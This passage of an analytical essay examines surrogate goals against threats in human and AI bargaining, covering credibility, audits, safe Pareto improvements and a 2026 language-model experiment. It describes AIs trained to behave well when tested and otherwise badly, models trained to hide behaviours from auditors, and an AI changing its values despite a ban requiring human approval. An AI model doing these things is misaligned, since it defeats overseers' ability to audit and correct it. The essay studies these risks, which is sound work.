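Alice could falsely claim to dread the sphere. If Bob believed her, he would threaten to make one, she would refuse, and he would make a sphere that she did not mind. Her expected loss per threat would fall from 260 to 0, compared with 60 under a real surrogate goal. Baumann mentions this option but sets it aside because Bob might detect the lie. Since a liar gains more from being believed than an honest Alice does, Bob should give little weight to her claim even when it is true.

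Once she really has the surrogate goal, she has a motive to hide it. By her new values, telling Bob gains her nothing, because the platinum sphere now horrifies her as much as death. She expects to lose 60 in concessions and 200 from execution whether he threatens her with death or with the sphere. Telling anyone else can only hurt her, since it may bring new threats. Baumann concludes that it is easier to announce the change before making it, though that is also when she has most reason to exaggerate.

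Bob could judge Alice's goals by her actions rather than her words. She looks before she crosses the road, sees doctors and avoids dark alleys, which is evidence that she wants to live. She does nothing about platinum spheres, because there are none. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann describes this as a tension between credibility and non-interference. A good surrogate goal never distracts the agent from its original goals, but an agent that never acts on a goal gives observers no evidence that it has one.

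Oesterheld and colleagues worry, for example, that an agent which minds burned money might waste resources campaigning against art installations that burn banknotes. A designer would want to prevent such campaigning, but it would also quickly convince a rival that the agent's aversion was real. This conflict between avoiding waste and being believed is greatest for a dormant goal, which matters to the agent only under threat, because a rival can't observe any sign of the goal before the first threat.

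Baumann suggests that an agent might spend something on its surrogate goal to establish credibility, though this would waste some resources. Such spending is limited evidence of sincerity. Being believed saves a sincere Alice 200 per threat and a pretender 260, at least until somebody finds him out, so the pretender could spend more on a campaign against platinum and still benefit. Alice's spending would give Bob better evidence if she did it when she thought nobody was watching.

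Often Bob will not study Alice before threatening her. A man who throws a punch doesn't check whether his opponent minds being hit in the face, because practically everybody does. Baumann's fighter therefore gains nothing by claiming to mind a tap on the chest more. Against a stranger, b is roughly the share of people who hold the surrogate goal. Under the base figures, Bob would go on threatening lives until about 87% of people dreaded the sphere, even if spheres cost him nothing, so the surrogate goal would not protect early adopters from him. Baumann infers that under such circumstances nobody can really introduce a surrogate goal alone, and he thinks this may be part of why we rarely see one.

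Software has an advantage here because a developer can give every copy of a widely used model the same surrogate goal at once. A threatener then only has to find out which model he is dealing with.

### When the threatener is unsure how much the target cares

Bob may accept that Alice dislikes the sphere and still have only a vague idea how much. For this case, Baumann, in his 2019 note on uncertainty, puts his comparison of the two goals' vulnerability into symbols. X_O and X_S are the threatener's uncertain estimates for the original and the surrogate, and U(x), which rises with x, is the threatener's utility from threatening a goal of vulnerability x. The threatener chooses the surrogate only if

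E[U(X_S)] > E[U(X_O)],

where E stands for the average over his uncertainty.

If U is a straight line, only the average vulnerabilities matter, and a surrogate that is slightly more vulnerable on average deflects the threat. Otherwise, Bob's uncertainty about the vulnerabilities matters too. He probably knows fairly well how much people want to live, so nearly all of his uncertainty is about the surrogate. Suppose he knows the original's vulnerability exactly. If there is any chance that the surrogate is less vulnerable, a sufficiently cautious threatener will prefer to target the original, however vulnerable the surrogate is on average.

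To get explicit conditions, Baumann assumes that both estimates are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This is plausible if vulnerability is the product of many independent factors. Let μ be the mean of the logarithm and σ its standard deviation. The average of X^a is then exp(aμ + a²σ²/2), so for U(x) = x^a, with a above zero, the threatener chooses the surrogate if

μ_S + aσ_S²/2 > μ_O + aσ_O²/2.

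Baumann's second example is U(x) = 1 − 1/x. It describes a threatener for whom picking a nearly invulnerable target is a disaster, while vulnerability beyond a certain level adds little. The average of 1/X is exp(−μ + σ²/2), and the condition becomes

μ_S − σ_S²/2 > μ_O − σ_O²/2.

The sign in front of the spread has changed, so uncertainty about the surrogate now makes this threatener less willing to target it. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the original and 1 for the surrogate, μ_S has to exceed μ_O by (1 − 0.04)/2 = 0.48, which makes the surrogate's median vulnerability about 1.6 times the original's. The mean of a lognormal quantity also rises with its spread, which adds another 0.48 to the exponent. The surrogate's mean vulnerability therefore has to be exp(0.96), or about 2.6, times the original's before this threatener will target it.

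Baumann calls the result a severe loss of bargaining power, if such a surrogate is possible at all. He thinks a designer can mostly influence μ_S, because σ_S is the spread of the threatener's estimate. Anything that does reduce this spread is therefore valuable. If Alice could reduce σ_S from 1 to 0.5, the surrogate would need to be only about 1.2 times as vulnerable on average.

Some threateners prefer the uncertainty. With U(x) = x² and the same two standard deviations, the two threats are equally attractive when the surrogate is only about 0.62 times as vulnerable on average. This fits an extortionist who sends the same message to thousands of people and pursues only those who panic, because he loses little on the rest and makes most of his money from those few. With U(x) = √x, which has mildly diminishing returns, the surrogate has to be about 1.3 times as vulnerable. Baumann doesn't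 know whether real threateners have utility functions that make the trade-off severe.

The model leaves out disbelief, which he treats as a separate problem. A lognormal quantity is never zero, so Bob always thinks that Alice minds the sphere at least a little. If Bob thought there was even a 1% chance that she didn't mind it at all, the average of 1 − 1/x would be minus infinity, and a threatener of the second type would never choose the surrogate.

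### What the target has to recognise

A threatener who makes a surrogate threat also needs Alice's side to recognize it as one. In the method of Oesterheld and colleagues that translates surrogate threats into ordinary ones, a language model first checks whether the message contains a surrogate threat. If it wrongly finds none, it responds to the message without translating it. The model also has instructions not to give in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. If it misses the significance of a threat to burn $100, that threat looks just as pointless.

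If the agent overlooks one surrogate threat in ten, the threat is again worth 44.8 to Bob, the same as if he were only 90% sure that the agent had the surrogate goal. The two probabilities multiply, so if he is 95% sure of the goal and expects the agent to recognise 95% of surrogate threats, V_S is about 45.

The opposite mistake is to see a surrogate threat where there is none. Some models that Oesterheld and colleagues tested took "burning money" as a figure of speech for wasting it, so they gave in to pointless threats until a clearer prompt corrected them. An agent that made this mistake would be easy to exploit, because a rival could make it give in by threatening to waste $100 on a dinner he wanted anyway.

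A surrogate goal should not change how an agent responds to natural events. If a bush fire threatens a house full of cash, the agent should value the cash as its owner does, with no additional aversion to its burning. Trades are harder than natural events to distinguish from threats. Suppose a sculptor is planning a platinum sphere and offers to make a cube instead if Alice pays him a fee. If he would have made the sphere anyway, he is offering a trade, and Alice has no reason to pay if her surrogate goal is dormant. But she cannot observe whether he would have made it anyway. If he hears that she pays threateners, he has an incentive to present his plans as a threat.

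Bob must also be able to show that he has carried out the threat. A death is hard to fake, but he could plate a lead ball with platinum, or burn counterfeit notes and keep the real ones. If nobody can tell the difference, faking is cheaper than following through and does as much for his reputation. Alice would foresee this and think Bob very unlikely to make a real sphere, and under the simple rule she refuses if that probability is below one in ten. A surrogate goal should therefore concern something that leaves a public trace, such as sending digital currency to an address from which nobody can spend it.

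Bob may need to prove beforehand that he has the money to burn. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that deal with other organisations' agents, includes cryptographic certificates for such claims. An agent could certify that it has enough money without revealing its balance.

### Letting the threatener check

Baumann hopes that the credibility problem may disappear for advanced AI, because threateners might run faithful simulations of the target and developers could build in the surrogate goal from the start. Alice would then not have to announce a suspicious change of heart. But the developer would still have a motive to pretend, since it would like threateners to believe in a goal they can threaten without harming its customers.

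A simulation would be more convincing. If Bob could run a copy of Alice's agent, ten sphere threats would be almost conclusive, since an agent that gives in 60% of the time would refuse all ten only about once in 10,000 trials. He could also use the copy to find the largest demand she would meet, and in the base case he would learn that he should demand almost 500 instead of 100. Alice would do better to let a trusted auditor run the tests and report only whether the agent treats the two kinds of threat alike.

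#### Reading the agent

Game theorists have long imagined agents that read each other's source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reviews the results. The standard constructions mostly compare programs instead of analysing them, so an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself but fails to recognise a differently written program that does the same thing. In a 2013 tournament where arbitrary programs received one another's code, the top three programs ignored the code and played randomly.

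Language models have made it more practical to analyze such programs. The best models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) scored above 85% on a benchmark of reasoning about them. In Glass's game, the players are short documents in plain English, and a language model reads both and decides whether one player shares a sum with the other. Players that share only with cooperators do best. A player that is misread can lose a lot, because one share received makes up for about five shares given. However, the model applies each document as written, so no player can lie about its strategy. The game therefore leaves out Bob's difficulty, which is that Alice may hand him a document that her agent doesn't follow.

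The threatener would first have to make sure that the agent he examined is the one that answers him. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents from different organisations, lists this among its requirements. He has to be able to check both the model and its prompt, because behaviour depends on both and a surrogate goal may well be in the prompt. For the model, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype, FlashProve, that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove cryptographically that a given response came from it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the proofs carry an overhead of 70 to 95 times, which is too much for ordinary conversation but acceptable for a single decision about a large sum.

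Bob can know which model answered without knowing its goals. A pretender could train an agent to give in to sphere threats when it seems to be under test and refuse them otherwise. The agent would pass every identity check because the same model gives both answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes this as a basic limit of behavioural testing. Models can learn to recognise evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and developers can deliberately train them to behave well under evaluation and badly in deployment.

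The closest evidence on how often an auditor would catch such a trick comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat, and in 58.0% when it had the best additional tool. That tool used a second model to generate many varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than the best tool that only prompted it.

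Suppose an audit catches 58% of fake surrogate goals and never raises a false alarm. If Bob starts at b = 0.5, a clean audit raises b to about 0.70, which is still too low for even a free sphere to tempt him. If he starts at 0.9, a clean audit raises b to about 0.96, and the α that Alice needs falls from 4.6 to about 1.6. So an audit this accurate helps a target that is already fairly credible.

Bob's auditor would have an easier task in one respect, because he knows which behaviour to ask about. The investigator was also Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026. But the best tools lost most of their advantage when Sheshadri and colleagues used the training method that made models hardest to audit, and a pretender would choose that method.

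Outsiders also rarely get this much access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models' misalignment posed little risk. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review, though it redacted nothing. They call their review relatively lightweight. An anonymous extortionist is unlikely to get more access than these invited reviewers did.

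#### Checking the commitment instead of the goal

It may also be unclear what Bob would look for. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) finds technical and conceptual problems both in attributing goals from behaviour and in searching for them in a model's internal states. Fortunately for Alice, Bob only needs to know q_S, because an agent that must pay in the right circumstances is as good a target for him as one that actually dreads the sphere.

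DiGiovanni mentions subagents that have to follow auditable instructions as a possible form of credible commitment between AI systems. He also asks whether people could prove to counterparts that their AI will not bargain more aggressively by giving it a surrogate goal and delegating fully to it. The idea is that counterparts could simply verify the modification. He lists this as a question for research, and the audits above suggest that verification would be harder than the idea assumes.

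Commitments about actions are easier to verify. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) run an agent inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which holds whatever the contract covers, such as money or a passport. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Both parties can verify the software that is running. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to inspect the agent, and it holds even if the agent is malicious.

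Concession equivalence doesn't fit directly into such a contract, because it compares the agent's answer with the answer it would have given to a different threat. But a contract can name an "expert", such as a fixed model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as true. In Ciliberto and colleagues' example, the expert rates hotels. Alice could appoint an expert that translates a surrogate threat into the ordinary threat and decides whether to pay, and bind her agent to pay exactly when the verdict is to pay. Bob could then inspect the procedure without needing to know what anyone wants.

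The Airlock controls only what Alice puts into it. If she deposits 100 and keeps 900 elsewhere, a sphere threat can win Bob at most 100, while a death threat may win him all 1,000. He would be indifferent between the two threats only if he demanded no more than the deposit. Alice would also have to publish a promise to pay extortionists, and sign it before she had any motive to keep quiet.

#### Building a record

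Bob might also learn from what happened to earlier threateners. If Alice has paid one of them to prevent a sphere, b rises to nearly 1, since we assume nobody pays to protect a goal they don't have. A refusal is ambiguous, because a sincere Alice also refuses 40% of the time. Starting from 0.9, one refusal lowers b to about 0.78, and then no discount on the sphere is enough to make Bob threaten the surrogate goal again.

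Someone has to make the first sphere threat, but at b = 0.9 nobody wants to. If the sphere costs Bob 39 instead of 40, a first attempt is worth about 7 less to him than a death threat. It has a 54% chance of showing him that the goal is real, after which he gains 0.2 on each later threat. He would need to expect about 65 more threats against Alice for the first attempt to be worthwhile. She could encourage an earlier attempt by setting the sphere's cost to Bob below 8.7 at first, then raising it again once she had paid somebody in public.

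A pretender could stage the same scene with a friend who later returned the money, so the record is convincing only if the threatener is plainly independent. The record must also belong to the agent now being threatened. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that a reputation system depends on persistent identity, since otherwise an agent can come back under a new name. Alice's record could lose its value even if her agent kept its name. If the provider replaced the model, Bob could infer little from the old model's payments about how the new one would respond.

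## Whether the target will answer both threats alike

Even if Bob knew exactly how Alice's agent behaves now, he would have to guess what she will tell it later. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Oesterheld describes an owner who lets an AI system manage his money. Somebody threatens to report the owner's online bank account unless the AI pays $20. To protect himself, the owner opens a dummy account that he doesn't care about and tells the AI that a report against it would be as bad as one against the real account. The owner loses nothing if the dummy is reported, so he would rather the AI didn't pay when the dummy is threatened. Oesterheld concedes that the scheme fails if the owner can secretly tell the AI to ignore those threats.

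A small change in the agent's behaviour is enough to stop the deflection. In the base case, if q_S falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and q_O is unchanged, V_S is 50 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 40, while V_O is still 52, so Bob goes back to threatening Alice's life. Lowering the sphere's cost to Bob offers little protection. If it costs him 39 instead of 40, he prefers the sphere only if the agent gives in to sphere threats at least 59.8% of the time. Even if it costs him nothing, the agent must give in at least 52% of the time.

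Step by step, the objection to surrogate goals is this:

1. If the agent refuses a surrogate threat and the threatener carries it out, the principal loses nothing it originally valued.
2. If the agent gives in, the principal loses R.
3. So once threats fall on the surrogate, the principal gains from every additional refusal.
4. The principal can make the agent refuse more often.
5. The threatener foresees this and expects q_S to be lower than q_O.
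6. He therefore threatens the original values.

When a surrogate goal works, carrying out a threat against it doesn't harm the principal, but giving in still does. The principal therefore clearly has a motive to resist such threats more than ordinary ones. The dispute is about whether the principal can act on that motive and whether the threatener can tell.

If Bob cannot tell whether Alice's agent will answer both threats alike, he should expect it to refuse every sphere threat. Alice loses 60 per threat if her agent bargains as before. If she instructs it to refuse every sphere threat and Bob doesn't foresee this, she loses nothing. If he does foresee it, he threatens her life and she loses 260. Changing the instructions therefore leaves her better off on average unless Bob foresees the change at least 23% of the time.

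Alice can also profit without treating the two kinds of threat differently. Oesterheld imagines an owner choosing which of ten AIs to hire. If the owner expects most threats to fall on a surrogate goal, he has reason to choose a more hawkish AI, one that gives in less to threats of any kind. The threatener doesn't know which AI the owner would otherwise have hired, so he can't tell whether he is being cheated and may refuse to engage with the surrogate goal at all.

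In the base case, each extra refusal saves Alice 100. She loses an average of 500 from it if the threat was against her life and nothing if it was against the sphere. Once more than four in five threats are against the sphere, she does better by refusing more threats of both kinds. The temptation to do so therefore grows as the surrogate goal diverts more threats to the sphere.

Suppose she hires a hawkish AI that gives in to half of all threats. Both threats are then worth 40 to Bob, so he is indifferent between them, but he gets 12 less than before the surrogate goal. Going back to death threats gains him nothing on this occasion, but he might do so as a policy because it makes the hawkish AI a bad choice for her. If he threatens only her life, she loses 50 in concessions and 250 in realized harm, a total of 300, compared with 260 under the old AI.

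### The merchant's instructions

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, put a general form of this worry to Oesterheld and credited it to a critique by Vojta Kovarik. The theory of safe Pareto improvements assumes that players approach a game the same way whether or not such improvements exist, but people who know about them may bargain differently from the start.

Suppose the caravan carries goods worth 10, and the caravan and the bandits must each spend 1 on food. If the bandits come with real guns and the caravan gives in, goods worth 2 get trampled and the two sides split the rest. If the caravan resists, the goods are lost and each side loses another 1 from injuries. With toy guns, nothing gets trampled, and a caravan that resists keeps everything (here its guards don't play dead). The caravan's payoff comes first.

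| | Bandits bring real guns | Bandits bring toy guns |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Caravan resists | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

The bandits can also leave the caravan alone and forage, which gives them 0 and the caravan 9.

Without toy guns, this game has two kinds of equilibrium. In the first, the bandits rob and the caravan gives in. In the second, the caravan resists at least three times in five and the bandits stay away. If the first is the custom, toy guns look like an improvement for everyone, because both sides do better with them whether the caravan gives in or resists.

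But the merchant who sends out the caravan also chooses its instructions. If the bandits bring toy guns, resisting earns 9 and giving in earns 4, so the merchant orders the caravan to resist, and the bandits' payoff falls from 3 to −1.

The same thing can happen in a large population where nobody plans it. Suppose many merchants meet many bands of bandits at random, and a share ε of the bands still carries real guns. A caravan that always resists earns an average of

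9(1 − ε) − 2ε,

and one that always gives in earns

4(1 − ε) + 3ε.

Resisting earns more whenever ε is below one half. If successful caravans are copied more often than unsuccessful ones, resistance spreads without any merchant having to intend it. Toy guns spread first, because they suit the bandits whatever the caravans do, and resistance follows as soon as most bandits have switched.

The bandits' next move depends on their alternatives. If they can earn 1 by farming, they will do that, which is good for the merchant. But if the armed men were rangers who kept the road free of monsters and took their payment by force, their switch to farming would leave both sides worse off. Under the old custom, each side earned 3. Without the rangers, using the road would earn the merchant −1, so he would stay at home and earn 0, while the rangers would earn 1 as farmers. Oesterheld's bank example is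 similarly ambiguous, since the person demanding $20 may have a reasonable claim to it.

Bandits who foresee the merchant's order may never use toy guns. If they can visibly commit to real guns first, the caravan's best reply is to give in, and the bandits keep their payoff of 3. If the merchant has meanwhile committed the caravan to resisting, both sides follow through and people get shot.

### Promising to bargain as before

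If the caravan promises only to treat toy guns like real ones, it can keep that promise by resisting everybody. The bandits need a stronger promise that the caravan will resist both kinds exactly as often as it would resist real guns if they were the only kind. Under this promise, the bandits gain 1 from toy guns whether the caravan gives in or resists. Under the weaker one, they may exchange a payoff of 3 for one of −1, so they would be foolish to give up their real guns for it.

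If a merchant were known to keep the stronger promise, his caravans would face toy guns and earn 4 when they gave in, while his competitors' caravans would face real guns and earn 3. That could reverse the drift towards resistance, as long as bandits can tell his caravans from the others and the lower price of toy guns doesn't attract too many bandits.

Bandits can see whether the caravan treats the two kinds of gun alike, but not what it would have done if nobody had invented the arrangement. Even the merchant may not know how he would have instructed his caravans in that world, and if it differs enough from ours, the question may have no definite answer.

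A threatener who deals with the same target repeatedly has less need to know whether it will answer both threats alike. If the same bandits return and go back to real guns after any change in the caravan's behaviour, a caravan that resists toy guns gains 5 once and then loses 1 at every later robbery. It would therefore keep its old behaviour if it expected more than five later robberies.

#### Two standards

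DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions that a counterpart might want an agent to meet before joining a safe Pareto improvement. *Participation independence* requires the agent to make the same demands whether or not the counterpart takes part. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the same demands as if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would not take part.

Suppose an agent asks for 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart joins the arrangement. Its demand doesn't depend on what the counterpart does, so it satisfies participation independence. But it may have chosen 60% because it expected the counterpart to join, which would make a clash less damaging. If it would have asked for only 50% had it known the counterpart wouldn't join, its demand depends on what it believed when it chose, so it violates foreknowledge independence.

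A target's equivalent of demanding more is giving in less often. Alice's hawkish AI gives in half the time whichever goal Bob threatens, so it satisfies participation independence. It also satisfies concession equivalence, and fails only foreknowledge independence, because without the sphere Alice would have hired an AI that gives in 60% of the time.

DiGiovanni defends participation independence on the grounds that, by construction, joining leaves a counterpart in no worse a bargaining position than refusing. This is true of Bob, who gets 40 from the hawkish AI either way. But he would have got 52 if nobody had thought of surrogate goals, and participation independence does not address that loss. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the precise argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear, although some researchers think the condition is important. The example of the hawkish AI suggests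 one argument for it, which is that a threatener who expects to lose from the spread of surrogate goals has a reason to build a reputation for ignoring them, even if ignoring them gains him nothing in the current case.

#### What participation independence can achieve

Participation independence holds automatically in one formal setting. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies players who submit computer programs that can read one another. A *renegotiation program* contains a default program. It computes the outcome that would result if both sides played their defaults, and if both sides' programs specify the same improvement on that outcome, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise it plays its default.

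In their example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting. The first principal values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, while the second values slot 1 at 1 and slot 2 at 3. Both value slot 3 at 1 and no meeting at 0. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, no meeting takes place. With renegotiation programs, the assistants can settle on slot 3 instead.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will prefer some renegotiation program to an ordinary one, given two assumptions. The first is that players who expect the same payoff from either program choose the one that renegotiates. The second is that players believe nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, meaning that if no renegotiation takes place, the other program responds as it would have to their default. Because the players submit their programs independently, neither can adjust its default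 to what the other actually submits, so participation independence holds automatically.

But a player can still choose a tougher default in the first place. Suppose the first player thinks that the other will insist on slot 2 with probability h and otherwise accept slot 1. Without renegotiation, insisting on slot 1 earns 3(1 − h) on average and accepting slot 2 earns h, so the player should insist only if h is below three quarters. With slot 3 as the fallback, insisting earns 3 − 2h and accepting earns 1, so insisting is at least as good for every h. A player who is 90% sure of a stubborn counterpart would therefore accept slot 2 without the fallback but insist on slot 1 with it. If that counterpart does not renegotiate, the two never meet. Foreknowledge independence would have ruled out this change of default.

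The belief that nobody punishes renegotiation may also be too optimistic. DiGiovanni notes that agents might base their demands on coarse information, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements. An agent that doesn't use them could then bargain harder against every agent that does.

### Who decides how hard to bargain

Only someone who still holds the original values has an incentive to refuse more often. Alice loses that incentive if she really changes herself. She now dreads the sphere as much as death, so by her own values she loses an average of 500 by refusing a sphere threat and 100 by giving in, just as with death threats. She makes her other choices, including which lawyers and AIs to hire, with the same dread.

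A principal who delegates keeps the original values and may have years to act on them. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's example of putting an AI in charge of his resources in 20 years. If knowing that he will use surrogate goals leads him to make many decisions differently before then, such as how to train his AI systems, the AI will not bargain as it otherwise would have.

A principal can commit to the surrogate goal by hiring a bargainer who has a stake in it. Suppose Alice's contract with a lawyer makes his pay depend on what her payoffs would be if the sphere mattered to her. Even if he knows she doesn't care about platinum, he loses money if Bob makes the sphere, so he has reason to bargain as he would over her life and to ignore her if she begs him never to give in.

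The contract has to forbid other payments, and it also matters where the deductions from the lawyer's pay go. Suppose his pay falls by a fraction s of every loss, so that he loses 100s when he gives in and an average of 500s when he refuses, a difference of 400s. If the deductions go back to Alice, the two of them together are always 100 better off when he refuses, because the sphere destroys nothing that either of them values. They could share that gain through a secret bonus. If the deductions go to a charity instead, Alice still saves 100 when he refuses, but she would have to pay him more than 400s to do it. She would lose money on the bribe once s is above a quarter, which means that he must stand to lose more than 250 when Bob makes the sphere. Few lawyers would accept such terms for a serious threat, though an AI agent with the surrogate goal built in already counts the whole loss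 as its own.

Alice can still pick an aggressive lawyer. A similar problem arises with AIs, and in the AXRP interview Oesterheld replies that it is sometimes clear which AI the principal would have chosen. An owner may use the same AI in many dealings, including some where he can't use a surrogate goal because he can't credibly commit to it. If he also uses that AI where a surrogate goal applies, the threatener can tell from the other dealings how it bargains by default.

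This is the most practical answer to the objection, but it needs a lot of data. Bob would need to see how an agent responds to about 150 comparable threats to tell whether it gives in 60% or 50% of the time, if he accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the difference. He could get that many responses from a widely used model, but rarely from an individual. The comparison also works only if the owner's other dealings matter enough to determine which AI he chooses for them. If nearly all the threats the owner faces fall on surrogates, he will choose his regular AI with those threats in mind, and it will be just as hawkish in its other dealings.

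### Surrogate goal first, other commitments later

Oesterheld and Conitzer compare a safe Pareto improvement with a default in which each player tells its representative to play the original game as well as it can. Oesterheld later pointed out a gap in this justification for the improvement, and DiGiovanni restates the point. Although the improvement beats the default however the representatives play, it may not beat every other instruction the players could have given, so a player who is free to give any instruction may have no reason to choose it.

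Alice, for example, could tell her agent to refuse all threats, which would deter informed threateners. If a share z of threateners threatened her anyway, she would lose an average of 500z per potential threat, compared with 60 under a surrogate goal that deflects every threat. Refusing all threats would be better for her if z were below 12%.

Oesterheld proposes to solve this by splitting the decision in two, which he calls decision factorization. In the passage DiGiovanni quotes, Oesterheld says an agent should adopt its surrogate goal before it considers any further commitments.

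It matters whether Alice adopts the sphere before or after deciding to commit. Without any surrogate goal, she expects to lose 260 per threat by bargaining as usual and 500z by committing to refuse, so she should commit if z is below 52%. If she adopts the sphere first, a sphere threat is as bad by her new values as a death threat was before, so she compares the same two figures and reaches the same decision. But if she decides on the commitment first, knowing that tomorrow's threats will concern only a sphere, she loses nothing by her present values if she refuses, so she commits to refuse whatever z is.

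If the surrogate goal is in place first, whoever decides how to answer the threats has a stake in them. DiGiovanni concludes that the timing of surrogate goals matters more if counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence. A developer who trained a hard bargaining stance into a model before adding a surrogate goal would have the order wrong. DiGiovanni lists as an open question which bargaining decisions people would have to leave to successors that already have the goal. Baumann also advises introducing the surrogate goal before any threatener-hostile measure, but for a different reason.

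The right order does not remove foresight entirely, since Alice still designs the surrogate goal with her old values. She could make herself dread the sphere only half as much as death. Her later self would then refuse some high demands backed by a sphere threat that it would give in to if they were backed by a death threat. Bob therefore needs to check how strong the goal is as well as when Alice adopted it.

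Competition can also upset the order. DiGiovanni describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but can verify what the other has done only after a delay. Both may lock in their demands before seeing that the demands are incompatible. In such a race, an agent that stops to adopt a surrogate goal gives its rival time to commit first. Stopping might still be right, because an agent that commits early does so with little knowledge, and its rival may have decided to ignore the commitment anyway.

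### Whether the surrogate goal lasts

All of this assumes that Alice keeps dreading the sphere. Yudkowsky objected that an agent would leave such a goal out of its successor, since the feared event was likely to happen only because the agent feared it.

The strength of that incentive depends on how the agent ranks the two goals. If Alice dreads the sphere as much as death, she expects to lose 260 from either threat and gains nothing by dropping the goal. If she rated the sphere at 1,010 and death at 1,000, dropping the goal would save her 2 per threat. But Yudkowsky's honeypot was supposed to be the worst possible outcome. If Alice thought the sphere ten times as bad as death and gave in as often as before, she would expect to lose 2,060 from a sphere threat, and dropping the goal would save her 1,800. His objection is therefore much more serious when the surrogate goal far outweighs the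 original values than when the two matter equally.

Alice would be more tempted to protect the sphere with another surrogate. If she also came to dread a cube and Bob threatened that instead, she would save 200 per threat by her new values, as much as the sphere saved her by the old ones. Her original values would be safe as long as she dreaded both objects, because Bob could still threaten the sphere if he doubted that she dreaded the cube. Replacing the sphere with the cube would endanger those values, because Bob would have to learn about her new dread from scratch, and if he were only 90% sure of it, he would rather threaten her life.

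Yudkowsky suggested a possible repair: choose an event that would happen at least once anyway, so that the agent has some reason apart from threats to go on caring about it. He added that the goal would need a low enough weight that the agent spent only a little effort on preventing the event. Choosing an event that would happen anyway conflicts with the reason for choosing an odd-sized platinum sphere, which is that one never turns up by itself.

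Baumann's answer is that Alice should commit herself to no further changes, but he notes in a footnote that this would also stop her from changing her values for some other good reason she discovers later. A developer's ban can also come too early, before the AI has adopted a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war between AIs then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone. The exception would have to cover the first surrogate but not the cube that comes after it.

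An updateless agent avoids the stability problem, as Baumann points out, because it never changes its values and so has no added goal to drop. But it uses its original values to choose its policy towards sphere threats, knowing that most threats will concern the sphere. Bob then has to worry less about whether the policy will last and more about whether the agent chose a tougher policy because it expected threats to concern the sphere.

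## What has been tested in language models and in human attackers

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published an experiment on surrogate goals, the first they knew of. Their surrogate goal was the aversion to burned money described earlier.

### Teaching a model to answer both threats alike

The experiment used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted on topics ranging from shoplifting to genocide. People reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent firm called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its online directory. In the original threat, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, at a stated cost to itself. In the surrogate threat, it threatens to burn the same sum. Every scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener threatens to waste the money on something neither side cares about.

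The language model advises the target whether to give in. Oesterheld and colleagues collected 20 answers to each version and used the share in favor of giving in as an estimate of q. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2023 and 2024.

The models' ordinary behaviour complicated the experiment even before a surrogate goal was introduced. Some models hardly ever gave in, and an agent that refuses every threat responds to both kinds alike even without a surrogate goal. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that this comes from the training text, where someone who threatens to bake nine very salty loaves probably has a reason to think the other person would mind. They therefore told the models always to give in to highly effective threats and never to silly ones, and gave examples of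 both. The resulting q partly reflects these instructions. The two kinds of threat can still be compared, but the experiment can't be used to estimate how often an agent in ordinary use would give in.

They then tried four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

- **A prompt.** The model reads an explanation of surrogate goals, an instruction to adopt one, and examples of messages that do and don't contain a surrogate threat.
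- **Fine-tuning.** GPT-3.5 receives further training on about two thirds of the scenarios (69), and the other 32 serve as the test. For each surrogate threat, the training answer is in most variants simply an answer to the matching original threat, reasoning included. Oesterheld and colleagues thought this might confuse the model, but it worked surprisingly well.
- **Detect, translate, respond.** This is the translation method described earlier, with a separate context for each step.
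- **The same procedure with a trained translator.** GPT-3.5 learns the rewriting step from 71 scenarios, which leaves 30 for the test.

The separate contexts keep the responding model from seeing that the threatener would only burn money. If it could see this, it might give in less often because the user would not be harmed. A principal has the same incentive to refuse.

#### The measure and the results

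For each scenario, Oesterheld and colleagues compare the chance of giving in to the surrogate threat after the change with the chance of giving in to the original threat before it. They square the difference and average the squares over all scenarios. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

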